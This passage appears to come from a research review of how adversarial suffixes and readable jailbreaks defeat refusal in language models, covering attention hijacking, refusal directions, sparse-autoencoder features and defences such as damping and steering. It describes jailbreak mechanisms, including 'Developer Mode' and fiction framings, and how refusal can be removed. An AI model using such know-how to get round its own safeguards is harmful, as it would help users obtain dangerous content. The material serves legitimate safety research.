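Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length, so dilution by many unrelated features could also lower it. Another measurement by Arditi and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the activation's length. Each layer's attention component consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each assign their own attention weights. They projected each head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced these heads' contributions, compared with both no suffix and random suffixes. Dilution therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also adds less to the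 refusal reading.

At the last token, the same heads normally attend mostly to the instruction, which contains the harmful content. With the adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix instead, while random suffixes had much less effect. Arditi and colleagues describe this as the suffix "hijacking" the heads' attention. They caution that they studied only one suffix and one model and do not have a full account of the mechanism.

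### Attention hijacking across many suffixes

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They used the 2023 search method to make 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each from a single request. They then tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. They repeated the main tests with 100 suffixes for each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier graded the answers.

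They first looked at how a suffix affects the answer. In 1,000 successful attacks, they prevented the post-instruction tokens from attending to the suffix, and nearly all the attacks failed. Preventing other tokens from attending to it only occasionally made an attack fail. Blocking the post-instruction tokens' attention also made the attacks fail when the researchers supplied an agreeable first word for the answer. When they supplied a longer agreeable opening, it still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. A suffix therefore does more than produce the agreeable opening that the search aims for, so shallow safety training is not a complete explanation.

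In a reverse test, Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request, and copied the attention outputs at the post-instruction tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their text had not changed.

To compare suffixes, the researchers measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last post-instruction token. Let Y be the total output at one layer, and Y(T) the part that comes from a stretch of text T. The dominance of T is

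dominance of T = (Y(T) · Y) / (Y · Y)

where the dot is the same multiply-and-add operation as in projection. The dominance scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. Suppose the request contributes (1, 2) and the suffix (3, 0). The total is (4, 2), so the request has a dominance of 8/20, or 0.4, and the suffix 12/20, or 0.6. A high score means that a stretch of text largely determines the output, but it does not show whether that output favours or opposes refusal.

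The comparison covered 30 harmful requests with six kinds of added text, including random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a readable jailbreak that demands cooperation. Over the upper half of the layers, suffixes from the search were about 1.5 times as dominant as the other kinds. When an attack succeeded, the request's own contribution had usually shrunk greatly. The readable jailbreak had a less extreme effect, so a prompt can defeat refusals without dominating the output to this degree.

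Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, one of the layers where it was strongest, and there was no correlation in the first and last layers. The relationship persisted when the researchers looked only at attempts that the model had refused, so high dominance is not simply a by-product of a successful attack. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and dominance varied widely among failed attacks. High dominance seems typical of the most universal suffixes, but not enough to make a suffix universal.

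The researchers then damped the effect by reducing some of the contributions that individual heads carry from the user's text to the post-instruction tokens. They cut the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size, which doesn't require knowing which part of the text is the suffix. They tested this on about 1,500 prompts per model, chosen so that around 60% of the attacks worked before damping. The table gives percentages before and after damping. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

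| Model | Attack success rate | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 56.7 → 55.7 | 65.6 → 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 57.5 → 56.9 | 35.2 → 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 |

Attention weights must sum to one, so blocking attention to the suffix increases attention to the request. Refusal could then return either because the suffix no longer contributes or because the request receives more attention. Damping shrinks contributions after the model has set the weights, so it doesn't increase attention to the request in that layer. If suffixes worked only by taking attention from the request, damping should have had less effect than it did, which suggests that the content a suffix contributes also matters. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because damping one layer changes what later layers attend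 to, and some of the damped contributions may have come from the request.

### Suffixes compared with readable jailbreaks

If nonsense suffixes work by interference and readable jailbreaks by persuasion or instruction, the two might affect a model's activations differently. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for such differences in Qwen1.5-14B, MPT-7B and two versions of Vicuna. They applied 25 types of jailbreak, including role-play, style rules, split-up requests and suffixes found separately for each request, to 352 harmful requests.

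For each effective type of jailbreak, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the mean difference between middle-layer activations with and without the jailbreak at the end of the instruction. The changes that suffixes caused formed a separate cluster, even though every request had a different suffix. The jailbreak vectors of different types still pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, far above what random directions would give.

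Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector from the activations during successful jailbreaks of every type. Subtracting the suffix vector stopped all of the jailbreaks in the three models on which suffixes had worked well enough to calculate the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57–66% of them working, and some of those it seemed to stop had produced garbled answers. When the suffix vector was added to the activations during plain harmful requests, 79–93% of the requests succeeded, compared with 0–19% for a random vector.

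In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) compared the changes that jailbreaks make to activations with the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They tested adversarial suffixes and three kinds of readable jailbreak. All four moved activations against the refusal direction, and the changes were much closer to the opposite of that direction than chance would predict. The researchers then reset each activation's component along the refusal direction to its average for the same harmful requests without a jailbreak. This stopped nearly all the attacks of each kind, and they detected no loss of answer quality.

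The reset is stronger evidence than the similarity. If an attack left the refusal reading unchanged and worked some other way, restoring the reading to its usual level would have little effect. The result suggests that all four kinds of attack work only if they lower this reading. But it doesn't show what lowers the reading, and the cause could differ between kinds.

The same caution applies to the jailbreak vectors. Any successful jailbreak moves the model from being about to refuse to being about to comply, so the vectors should share a component whatever causes the change. Subtracting one vector pushes the model back towards refusal, which would also stop other jailbreaks. The shared component is evidence that jailbreaks lead to a common end state, and interference could be one of several ways to reach it.

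### Harmfulness apart from refusal

Ball and colleagues also measured a harmfulness direction, using harmful questions and harmless rewordings. Successful jailbreaks lowered the reading along this direction in most of the models, but not in proportion to how well they worked. A role-play jailbreak that succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen lowered it relatively little. Ball and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest that reducing perceived harmfulness may not be the only way to jailbreak a model.

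An earlier study by Andy Zou and others found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed Vicuna's representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues noted that this contrasts with their own results. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied suffixes for poems and lists) offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They argue that a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, and that each is clearest at a different token.

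They compared activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last post-instruction token in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The most informative cases were harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted and harmless ones that it wrongly refused. At the last token of the user's text, activations for these requests grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last post-instruction token, they grouped by whether the model refused. Leaving out the post-instruction tokens also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, so part of the decision seems to form at those tokens.

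Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse, so they designed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is also a kind of refusal.

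With suffixes, the refusal reading fell, but in some cases the harmfulness reading stayed high. A classifier based only on the harmfulness reading identified 100% of successful suffix attacks as harmful in Llama 2, 91% in Llama 3 and 100% in Qwen2. It identified only 42–75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, which suggests that persuasion more often makes the model represent a request as harmless. A suffix attack usually leaves information about harm in place but keeps it from triggering a refusal. Running the same test on harmless requests with suffixes attached would show whether the classifier is responding to the harm or just to the strange text.

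This makes it unlikely that the model no longer represents the harmful request at all, which is one form of the attention explanation. The harm is still readable at the end of the user's text, after the suffix. The failure comes later, when the post-instruction tokens collect information from the rest of the prompt. The result also changes how to interpret measurements at the last token. Zhao and colleagues point out that a jailbreak may resemble a harmless request there simply because the model is about to accept both.

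### More than one refusal direction

The difference-in-means method always produces one direction per layer and token, however many are involved in refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead trained directions so that adding one would make the model refuse, and removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They found many such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

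Some of these directions form a cone, meaning that any mixture of a few perpendicular directions in positive proportions also controls refusal. All the models tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the mixtures worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

Perpendicular directions can still affect one another. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, the reading along a second, perpendicular direction fell in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, under which removing either direction must leave the reading along the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that met this condition and affected refusal. Each was less effective alone than the difference-in-means direction, but removing four or more together from Gemma-2-2B was more effective.

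The interference formula uses the overlap between directions in a single activation. If perpendicular directions influence one another through later layers, small overlaps at one layer do not guarantee a small effect on the answer. Several refusal directions also give a suffix more possible targets. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes partly by targeting one of the independent directions. The resulting suffixes lowered the activation along that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Text can therefore change the activation along this direction, but the result does not show that ordinary suffixes do so. A study that compares a suffix with only one refusal direction could miss interference with another.

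*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 categories of refusal. It reports cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, with several pairs close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of refusal features, along with other features that shape the style of a refusal.

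Training may determine how many directions refusal involves. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) measures how each harmful prompt's activation differs from the average activation for harmless prompts. The average of these differences is the usual refusal direction, and their spread around it shows how many other directions are involved. The paper's main finding is that training a model on refusals with more varied openings can increase this spread and make removing the single direction less effective.

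Two results suggest that the single direction does not account for every refusal or every attack. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat, 79.9% of attacks succeeded without the model's default system prompt but only 22.6% with it. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse even with the direction removed, the suffix attack still succeeded 13.3% of the time, down from 27.1%. Some of the suffixes that still worked made the model answer in Italian or slang. The researchers had calculated the direction from instructions in ordinary English, which may not have covered such cases.

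### What a lower reading leaves open

Interference, a genuine compliance feature and a loss of attention to the request could all produce the same lower reading at the last token. The contributions of individual heads give more detail. For one head,

contribution to the refusal reading = the sum, over every token i, of w(i) × s(i)

where w(i) is the attention weight on token i and s(i) is how much that token would add to the reading if it received all the attention.

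Suppose the request's tokens have s = 10 and receive 20% of a head's attention, and the other tokens have s = 0. The head adds 2 to the reading. Adding a suffix with s = −1 that receives 60% of the attention cuts the request's share to 10%. The head now adds 10 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.6, or 0.4. Of the 1.6 drop, 1 comes from the request's smaller share and 0.6 from the suffix's own contribution. That contribution could be negative because the suffix contains a compliance feature or because unrelated features overlap with what the head reads.

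Loss of attention is an alternative to interference as an explanation for the activation at the last token. On this account, the refusal feature is weaker because less information about the request reaches that token, which doesn't require any overlap between features there. Interference would then explain at most the 0.6.

However, interference can also affect the attention weights. An attention head converts the activation at the post-instruction token into a short vector called a query, and the activation at each token it can attend to into another called a key. The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention the token receives. If a suffix token matches because it contains features that the head normally responds to, such as one for an instruction about how to answer, the head is working as trained, and attention remains a rival explanation to interference. But if the match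 comes from many unrelated features whose keys happen to overlap with the query, the suffix is attracting attention through interference.

Two properties of attention could make it especially vulnerable to interference. First, attention heads work with short vectors. In Llama 3 8B, queries and keys have 128 entries, so two random directions typically overlap by about 0.09, nearly six times as much as in the full activation of 4,096 entries. Training may offset this by letting only some features into each head. Second, attention weights grow exponentially with the scores. If a suffix starts with 10% of the attention and interference adds 2 to the score of each of its tokens, its share rises to about 45%, and a request that had 30% falls to about 18%.

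So the same suffix could show no interference at the last token but a great deal inside the attention heads. Blocking attention to the suffix would restore refusal whether or not interference occurred there, so the clearest result of Ben-Tov and colleagues does not settle the question. They also leave open which directions the hijacking amplifies and what role the MLPs play. To find out whether interference is involved, a researcher would have to break down the suffix tokens' attention scores by feature and check whether the features responsible are related to answering or refusing in ordinary text.

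## Measurements of named features in language models

A suffix lowers the refusal reading at the last token before the answer, but many different features could have changed that single number. If interference explains the drop, most of those features should be unrelated to the request and to compliance. If the suffix instead works through genuine but brittle features, they should be recognisable cues for complying. Researchers name features either by labelling the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or by building a direction for a chosen concept from texts that express it.

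### Features that weaken

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the dictionary entries behind refusal in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they took the ten entries whose directions aligned most closely with the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each entry affects the first word of the answer, which in a refusal is usually "I", and kept the 20 entries with the largest effect. When they skipped the first step, the Gemma search mostly returned entries for topics such as creativity and programming syntax, and changing those entries did little to stop refusals.

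To separate harm from refusal, the researchers ran the search on seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers call these refusal features, and they call those specific to certain categories harm features. Multiplying the refusal features' strengths by a negative number produced far more harmful answers than doing the same to the harm features.

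The harm features still help activate the refusal features. When the researchers reversed the harm features, the refusal features weakened by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Reversing a random set with 100 times as many entries weakened them by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This fits the finding by Jiachen Zhao and others that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

Yeo and colleagues then measured both groups of features during jailbreaks. They took harmful requests disguised in harmless-sounding wording from a public collection, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to make the harm explicit. The table shows how much weaker, in per cent, the features were with the disguised wording than with the explicit wording.

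| Model | Refusal features, jailbreak succeeded | Harm features, jailbreak succeeded | Refusal features, jailbreak failed | Harm features, jailbreak failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 73 | 49 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

In both models, the refusal features weakened about four times as much when the jailbreak succeeded as when it failed. The harm features barely changed in Llama. In Gemma they weakened considerably even when the jailbreak failed, so weaker harm features are not enough to prevent a refusal.

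These figures apply only indirectly to adversarial suffixes. Disguising a request removes some of its harmful words, which weakens the features that respond to them, whereas adding a suffix leaves the request's words and their activations unchanged. However, Yeo and colleagues found that the large fall in Gemma's harm features came mainly from the post-instruction tokens, whose activations a suffix can change.

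They also tested readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire, rather than nonsense strings, after finding the 2023 search ineffective on both models. The complete suffix weakened the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word that framed the request as fiction caused a large fall, and reversing the harm features after that word made little further difference. Across many suffixes, the tokens with the largest effects were plausible ones in Gemma but looked noisier in Llama.

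A word that marks a request as fiction is a genuine cue for compliance, so interference is not needed to explain the Gemma example. The noisier tokens in Llama could be a sign of interference, but Llama's dictionary was also coarser, with 8 entries per activation value, compared with 32 for Gemma. Nonsense suffixes would be a better test, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found effective ones for Gemma-2-2B.

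Even if applied to nonsense suffixes, this method would miss most of what the interference hypothesis predicts. It keeps only ten entries per layer out of tens of thousands and discards all those with a weak overlap, but under the hypothesis many weak overlaps add up. It also keeps only entries that point along the refusal direction, so it would never select an unrelated feature that a suffix switches on and that points against refusal. The method can show that refusal features weaken, but not which other features become active.

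### Features that strengthen

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026) presents directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts chosen for their relevance to AI safety, such as warmth and coldness, or pursuing a goal honestly and exploiting the reward system. For each pair, two language models wrote 1,000 stories about one concept and 1,000 about its opposite, in five languages and ten genres. Matching stories began from the same situation. Like the refusal direction, each direction is the difference between the mean activations on the two sets of stories.

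This method doesn't need a sparse autoencoder, and the directions are stable. When the researchers built each direction twice from separate halves of the stories, the two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. They also searched real conversations and web pages for text that scored high or low on each direction. Using a language model to judge the results, they found at least one genuine example for every pair.

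They then used a faster version of the 2023 search to find a separate suffix for each of 520 AdvBench requests and 100 from JailbreakBench. On AdvBench, the suffixes raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 56.9% in Qwen3-8B, from 6.5% to 38.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.6% to 9.8% in Gemma-2-9B. They averaged the activations at the last token before the answer, once with suffixes and once without, and ranked the concepts by how much their cosine similarity to the average changed between the two.

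The largest shifts in Qwen were nearly all from refusal to compliance. They included shifts from resisting a hypothetical framing to accepting it (0.196) and from refusing help with biological weapons to providing it (0.190). Gemma's largest shifts were similar, with the top one towards disclosing secrets in role-play (0.153). In Llama, the largest shift was towards gaming a preference model, the model that scores answers during training (0.152). Five of the pairs each appeared in four of the six top-ten lists, which cover three models and two sets of requests.

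One of those five is a shift from applying a policy to plain text towards complying with encoded requests. In Qwen, a shift towards fulfilling harmful requests written in cipher also ranked third on AdvBench. Scherbakov and colleagues take this as a sign that their directions can reveal interpretable structure in strings that people cannot read. If a model treats a garbled suffix as a kind of code, the suffix would be activating a genuine feature rather than causing interference. But random strings also look like code, and they rarely defeat refusals. The researchers report no measurements with random suffixes, so the shift may be a response to garbled text in general.

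Comparing Gemma with Llama gives another reason to want that control. The largest shift on AdvBench was almost the same size in both models, although suffixes worked about four times as often in Llama. The averages include failed attacks, so in Gemma they mostly reflect suffixes that did not work. A shift of this size therefore does not guarantee that a suffix will succeed, at least across models.

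The choice of concepts largely explains why these results appear to favour the genuine-feature explanation. The features that change have meanings related to safety, but the researchers chose all 1,036 pairs for a safety dictionary, including those for personality traits and styles of planning. If a suffix activated features for unrelated subjects, such as cooking or Portuguese grammar, the researchers would have no direction in the set to detect them with.

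Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a large projection may come from "a nearby or correlated direction". Interference would produce such a projection. In the earlier illustration, 100 unrelated features lowered the refusal reading by 1.56. If a researcher also had a direction for "refusing to help with weapons" that overlapped with the refusal direction by 0.8, the same 100 features would lower its reading by about 0.8 × 1.56, or 1.25, and the model would appear to have moved towards helping with weapons. A ranking of safety concepts would put those closest to the refusal direction at the top, even if none of them had caused the change.

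Many of the 1,036 directions lie close together. In Qwen, the direction for warmth and coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the one for empathy and indifference. Four underlying directions account for half of the variation in the set, and 46 account for 90%. The strongest runs roughly from good to bad and accounts for about 23% of the variation in Llama, so moving along it would change hundreds of readings at once.

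This may explain four entries in Llama's top ten for AdvBench that have no obvious connection with harmful requests: shifts from inclusive to exclusive design, from universal to privileged access, from removing to erecting barriers, and from guilt to innocence. Interference from unrelated features could have produced them, but the first three also run from good to bad, so a general shift in that direction could have produced those three.

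Dilution could also produce these shifts. It would lower a refused request's high cosine similarity to many refusal concepts, and the method counts each drop as a shift towards the opposite concept. Reporting plain projections alongside the similarities would show how much of the shift comes from dilution.

### Reversing the change

Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether the shifted directions affect behaviour. For each model, they took the five concepts that had shifted most at one layer, about 80% of the way through the model. At the last token before the answer, they pushed the activation back towards the safer concept by half the activation's length, using one direction at a time. As a control, they pushed equally hard along three random directions. The table shows average harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1 by the StrongREJECT grader.

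| Model | Requests | Suffix alone | Pushed along safety concepts | Pushed along random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3-8B | JailbreakBench | 0.474 | 0.105 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 0.371 | 0.192 | 0.318 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |
| Gemma-2-9B | JailbreakBench | 0.119 | 0.103 | 0.118 |

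The safety concepts had a large effect in Qwen and a moderate one in Llama. In Gemma, most attacks had failed even without the pushes, which made little difference. Random pushes of the same size produced about a third of the reduction on AdvBench in Qwen, so a push this strong can disrupt an attack even in an irrelevant direction. The rest of the reduction depends on direction. A push half as strong towards the less safe concepts raised Qwen's score to 0.586, while random pushes of that size lowered it slightly.

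The same steering hardly affected harmless requests. On 100 ordinary instructions, Qwen refused 0.6% of the time at the strongest setting, and the other two models never refused. But Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. The results may differ because this steering was limited to one token and one layer, and was only strong enough to cause a refusal when the model already had information that the request was harmful. That would agree with the evidence that harmfulness remains readable under a suffix.

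As with the reset by Yu and colleagues, steering shows that the model uses these directions, but it doesn't show what lowered the refusal reading.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the smallest change that restores refusal for each individual jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, starts with a refused request and a successful jailbreak version of it. Each step changes the activation at one token of the jailbreak along one direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, setting the projection onto that direction to its value at a matching token of the refused request. LOCA chooses the change that it estimates will bring the prediction for the first word closest to the original refusal, applies it, and recalculates before choosing the next.

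In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed an average of six to eight changes to restore refusal. At layers where it worked well, it needed about nine in Gemma-3-27B, ten in Qwen3-8B and twelve in Gemma-2-2B. Two earlier methods, including an adapted version of the one by Yeo and colleagues, often failed even with 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja attribute the difference to LOCA choosing a specific token for each change and recalculating after every step.

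These averages cover many types of jailbreak, unevenly represented in a dataset built with 35 methods. Refusal also counts as restored when the first word of the answer matches the first word of the model's refusal. This can mislead, because in 10% of the Llama pairs the refused request and the successful jailbreak already produced the same first word. The researchers therefore graded complete answers for 50 Llama cases, and LOCA again stopped more jailbreaks than the other methods.

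LOCA replaces the entire projection onto a direction, including whatever other features contribute to it, so one change can undo the effects of many features. In the illustration with 100 opposed features, a single change along the refusal direction would offset all 100 and restore the reading from 0.44 to 2. LOCA's result therefore doesn't show that only six or so features were involved, and it doesn't contradict the version of the interference hypothesis in which many small effects add up.

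The labels on the chosen directions are more informative. Kumar and Ahuja describe a readable jailbreak that told Llama to operate in a privileged "Developer Mode". Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal: strengthening a direction that responds to harmful requests, and weakening one that responds to requests for computer code. The code direction seems to be responding to a genuine cue, because the jailbreak borrowed the vocabulary of code requests, which are usually harmless.

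The same jailbreak was harder to interpret at layer 3, where restoring refusal took five changes. The first weakened an entry with no clear pattern. Others weakened entries for newsletters and website logins, and for full stops in texts about chemical companies. The last strengthened an entry that normally responds to harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. If the labels are right, unrelated features were affecting refusal, as we would expect if features interfere with each other. But Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread the last entry, and they blame most of the difficulty on sparse autoencoders.

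LOCA also works about equally well when it pairs tokens in the jailbreak with randomly chosen tokens of the original request, so the information it restores is not closely tied to particular words. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in a refused request share some information about safety, so that almost any of them can supply what is missing.

### Redundant features

Removing refusal by switching off features can take many changes, although restoring it takes only a few. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, using 861 harmful requests without suffixes. For each request, they started with dictionary entries aligned with the refusal direction and tried to discard those that had little effect on the first word of the answer. Setting the remaining entries to zero ended refusal on 70% of the requests in Llama-3.1-8B and 33% in Gemma-2-2B. Across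 all requests, these sets contained 110 different entries in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Switching off equal numbers of randomly chosen active entries had almost no effect.

Of the selected entries, 77 of the 110 in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were not active on the requests in question. When the researchers switched off only the active entries, the share of successes fell to 43% in Llama and 12% in Gemma, even though switching off an inactive entry should make no difference. They concluded that the inactive entries are backups, which become active when others are switched off. Earlier researchers had found similar self-repair in language models and named it the hydra effect.

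It is less clear what the backups are. In Llama, 74% of them activated on template tokens, nearly always the marker at the very start of the text. Because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the activation at this marker is the same for every request, so a feature there cannot represent whether the request is harmful. Yeo and colleagues excluded the same marker from their own study because its abnormally large activations looked like noise. But when Prakash's team forced some of the backups on at this marker in Gemma, the model called meditation potentially harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to discuss it.

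A further search by Prakash and colleagues found evidence for redundancy that doesn't depend on the backups. They used a statistical model that allows for pairs of features to look for features that interact with the first set. Switching off only the newly found features ended refusal in 330 of 372 cases in Llama, but in 8 cases, or 3%, in Gemma. At least in Llama, switching off either of two different sets of features can end refusal, and neither set is the complete mechanism.

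If other refusal features can take over when one weakens, a suffix that acts on a single feature should often fail. Taking attention away from the request would avoid this problem by cutting off the information that all the refusal features depend on. Interference could also avoid it, if it acted on the final reading after the separate features had added their contributions. This redundancy among refusal features therefore doesn't favour interference over attention as an explanation.

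LOCA's small numbers and the larger counts of 110 and 2,538 entries can both be correct. LOCA's numbers are averages per jailbreak, while the larger counts are totals over many requests. Also, restoring one route to refusal may be enough to make a model refuse, whereas removing refusal requires blocking every route.

### Whether the names can be trusted

Three of these four studies use sparse autoencoders, whose entries often have wrong or unhelpful labels. A language model usually writes an entry's label from the texts on which the entry is most active. In the study by Yeo and colleagues, one of Llama's refusal features has a label about advertising and promotional content. Most of the entries that Prakash and colleagues first identified as necessary for refusal had labels about punctuation or programming. They also sorted Llama's entries into categories of harm by the requests that activated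 them. People who sorted a sample of these entries by their labels and example texts chose the same category only 13% of the time.

These labels are so unreliable that they are only weak evidence for or against interference. Punctuation and programming features seem unrelated to refusal, so finding them among its causes would fit an interference account, but they may be mislabeled. Features whose labels seem related to refusal may be mislabeled too.

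A dictionary's training data also affect how well it represents refusal. Yeo and colleagues used dictionaries made for the pretrained models, which had not learned to refuse. When they reconstructed Gemma's refusal direction with such a dictionary, the result had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. Training the dictionary further on chat data raised the similarity to 0.98. A dictionary for a pretrained model loses some of the refusal direction and may describe part of refusal with entries that represent something else.

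Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders did about as well as trained ones on tests of interpretability and targeted edits. They also compared how well each type preserves a model's predictions when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the model's activations. Versions whose dictionary directions had stayed close to their random starting values matched or sometimes beat fully trained versions of the same type. When a simple classifier could use the five most useful entries instead of one, the versions with frozen random components were only 3–8% behind the trained ones. Studying a small group of entries together, as Yeo and colleagues did, therefore doesn't remove the doubt.

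The same result weakens the argument from interventions. Prakash and colleagues showed that their chosen entries affect refusal, unlike randomly chosen ones. But they chose entries partly for their alignment with the refusal direction, and switching off any active entry with that alignment lowers the refusal reading, whatever the entry represents. Suppose an entry has strength 5 and overlaps with the refusal direction by 0.2. It adds 1 to the reading, so setting it to zero lowers the reading by 1. Multiplying its strength by −3, as Yeo and colleagues did in Gemma, lowers the reading by 4.

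In the study by Yeo and colleagues, refusal features had a cosine similarity of 0.23 with the refusal direction, and harm features had a similarity of 0.19. In random dictionaries of the same size, even the most closely aligned entries would typically score below 0.1, so the alignment is probably not a coincidence. However, this does not show that each selected entry is a separate feature the model uses. Running the same search on a partly random dictionary would show how much of the result depends on having learned the right directions.

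Unusual inputs may make the readings even less reliable. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes to a text that would alter an autoencoder's readings. In most of the scenarios they tested, tiny changes could manipulate the concept readings while hardly affecting the language model's own activations. They conclude that such readings may be unsuitable for monitoring models without further processing.

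Li and colleagues attacked the autoencoder, whereas the search for an adversarial suffix targets the language model. A suffix changes the model's activations substantially, so some of the change in the autoencoder's readings must reflect a real change in the model. But Li and colleagues show that the readings can also change when the activations hardly do. If an autoencoder entry becomes active under a suffix, another method is therefore needed to confirm that the suffix switched on a feature in the model.

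The directions built from stories avoid these faults, but Scherbakov and colleagues computed them by averaging activations over the words of a story, then used them at a template token where the model is about to begin its answer. A direction that represents cruelty in a story may pick up something else at that token, such as the likely first word of the reply. The tests on real conversations and web pages don't rule this out, because they measured concepts expressed in the text itself.

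### The missing count

None of the four studies of refusal and jailbreak features reports how many features are active with and without a nonsense suffix. Gorton and Lewis made the equivalent count for attacked images in ResNet18. The concept directions cannot provide this count because nearly every direction has a nonzero value on every input, and there is no natural threshold below which a concept is inactive.

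Existing tools would allow the measurement in at least one model, Gemma-2-2B. The number of active entries can vary in the dictionaries that Yeo and colleagues used for that model, while in those for Llama only a fixed number of the strongest entries stay active. A researcher could take the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues made for Gemma and count the active entries at the post-instruction tokens for successful suffixes, failed ones and random strings of the same length. A higher count for the successful suffixes would be evidence for the version of the interference explanation in which many small effects add up.

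The count alone would not show whether the extra features oppose refusal. For that, the researcher would also need to calculate, for every entry in the dictionary,

contribution to the change = (strength with the suffix − strength without it) × overlap with the refusal readout

To compare genuine features with interference directly, one could add up the contributions from entries that predict compliance in ordinary text and, separately, the contributions from entries that do not. Any part of the change that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct would remain unexplained. That part could be large, because an autoencoder that keeps only a few entries active is likely to discard the many weak features that this form of interference depends on.

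## Experiments that alter a language model's representations

If a suffix works by adding up many weak features, removing those features should make it fail. A sparse autoencoder can roughly do this, because it rebuilds each activation from a limited number of dictionary entries and leaves out the rest. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted autoencoders into language models and measured how often suffixes still succeeded. They did this to study autoencoders as a defence, not to test for interference, but their measurements are also relevant to that question.

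### Replacing activations with reconstructions

Saiyed and colleagues took six open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and inserted a ready-made sparse autoencoder at one middle layer of each. Every later layer then works from the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The model's own weights stay the same. If x is the activation and e is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, then

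reconstruction = x − e

so the whole effect of the insertion comes from deleting e. Weak features are part of e, but so is anything else that the dictionary represents badly.

The researchers used the 2023 search to make suffixes for each model, once against the unaltered model and once against the altered one. In the second case, the search could take the autoencoder's effect into account. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on about 218 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

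| Model | Unaltered, no suffix | Unaltered, suffix made for it | Altered, no suffix | Altered, suffix made for the unaltered model | Altered, suffix made for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
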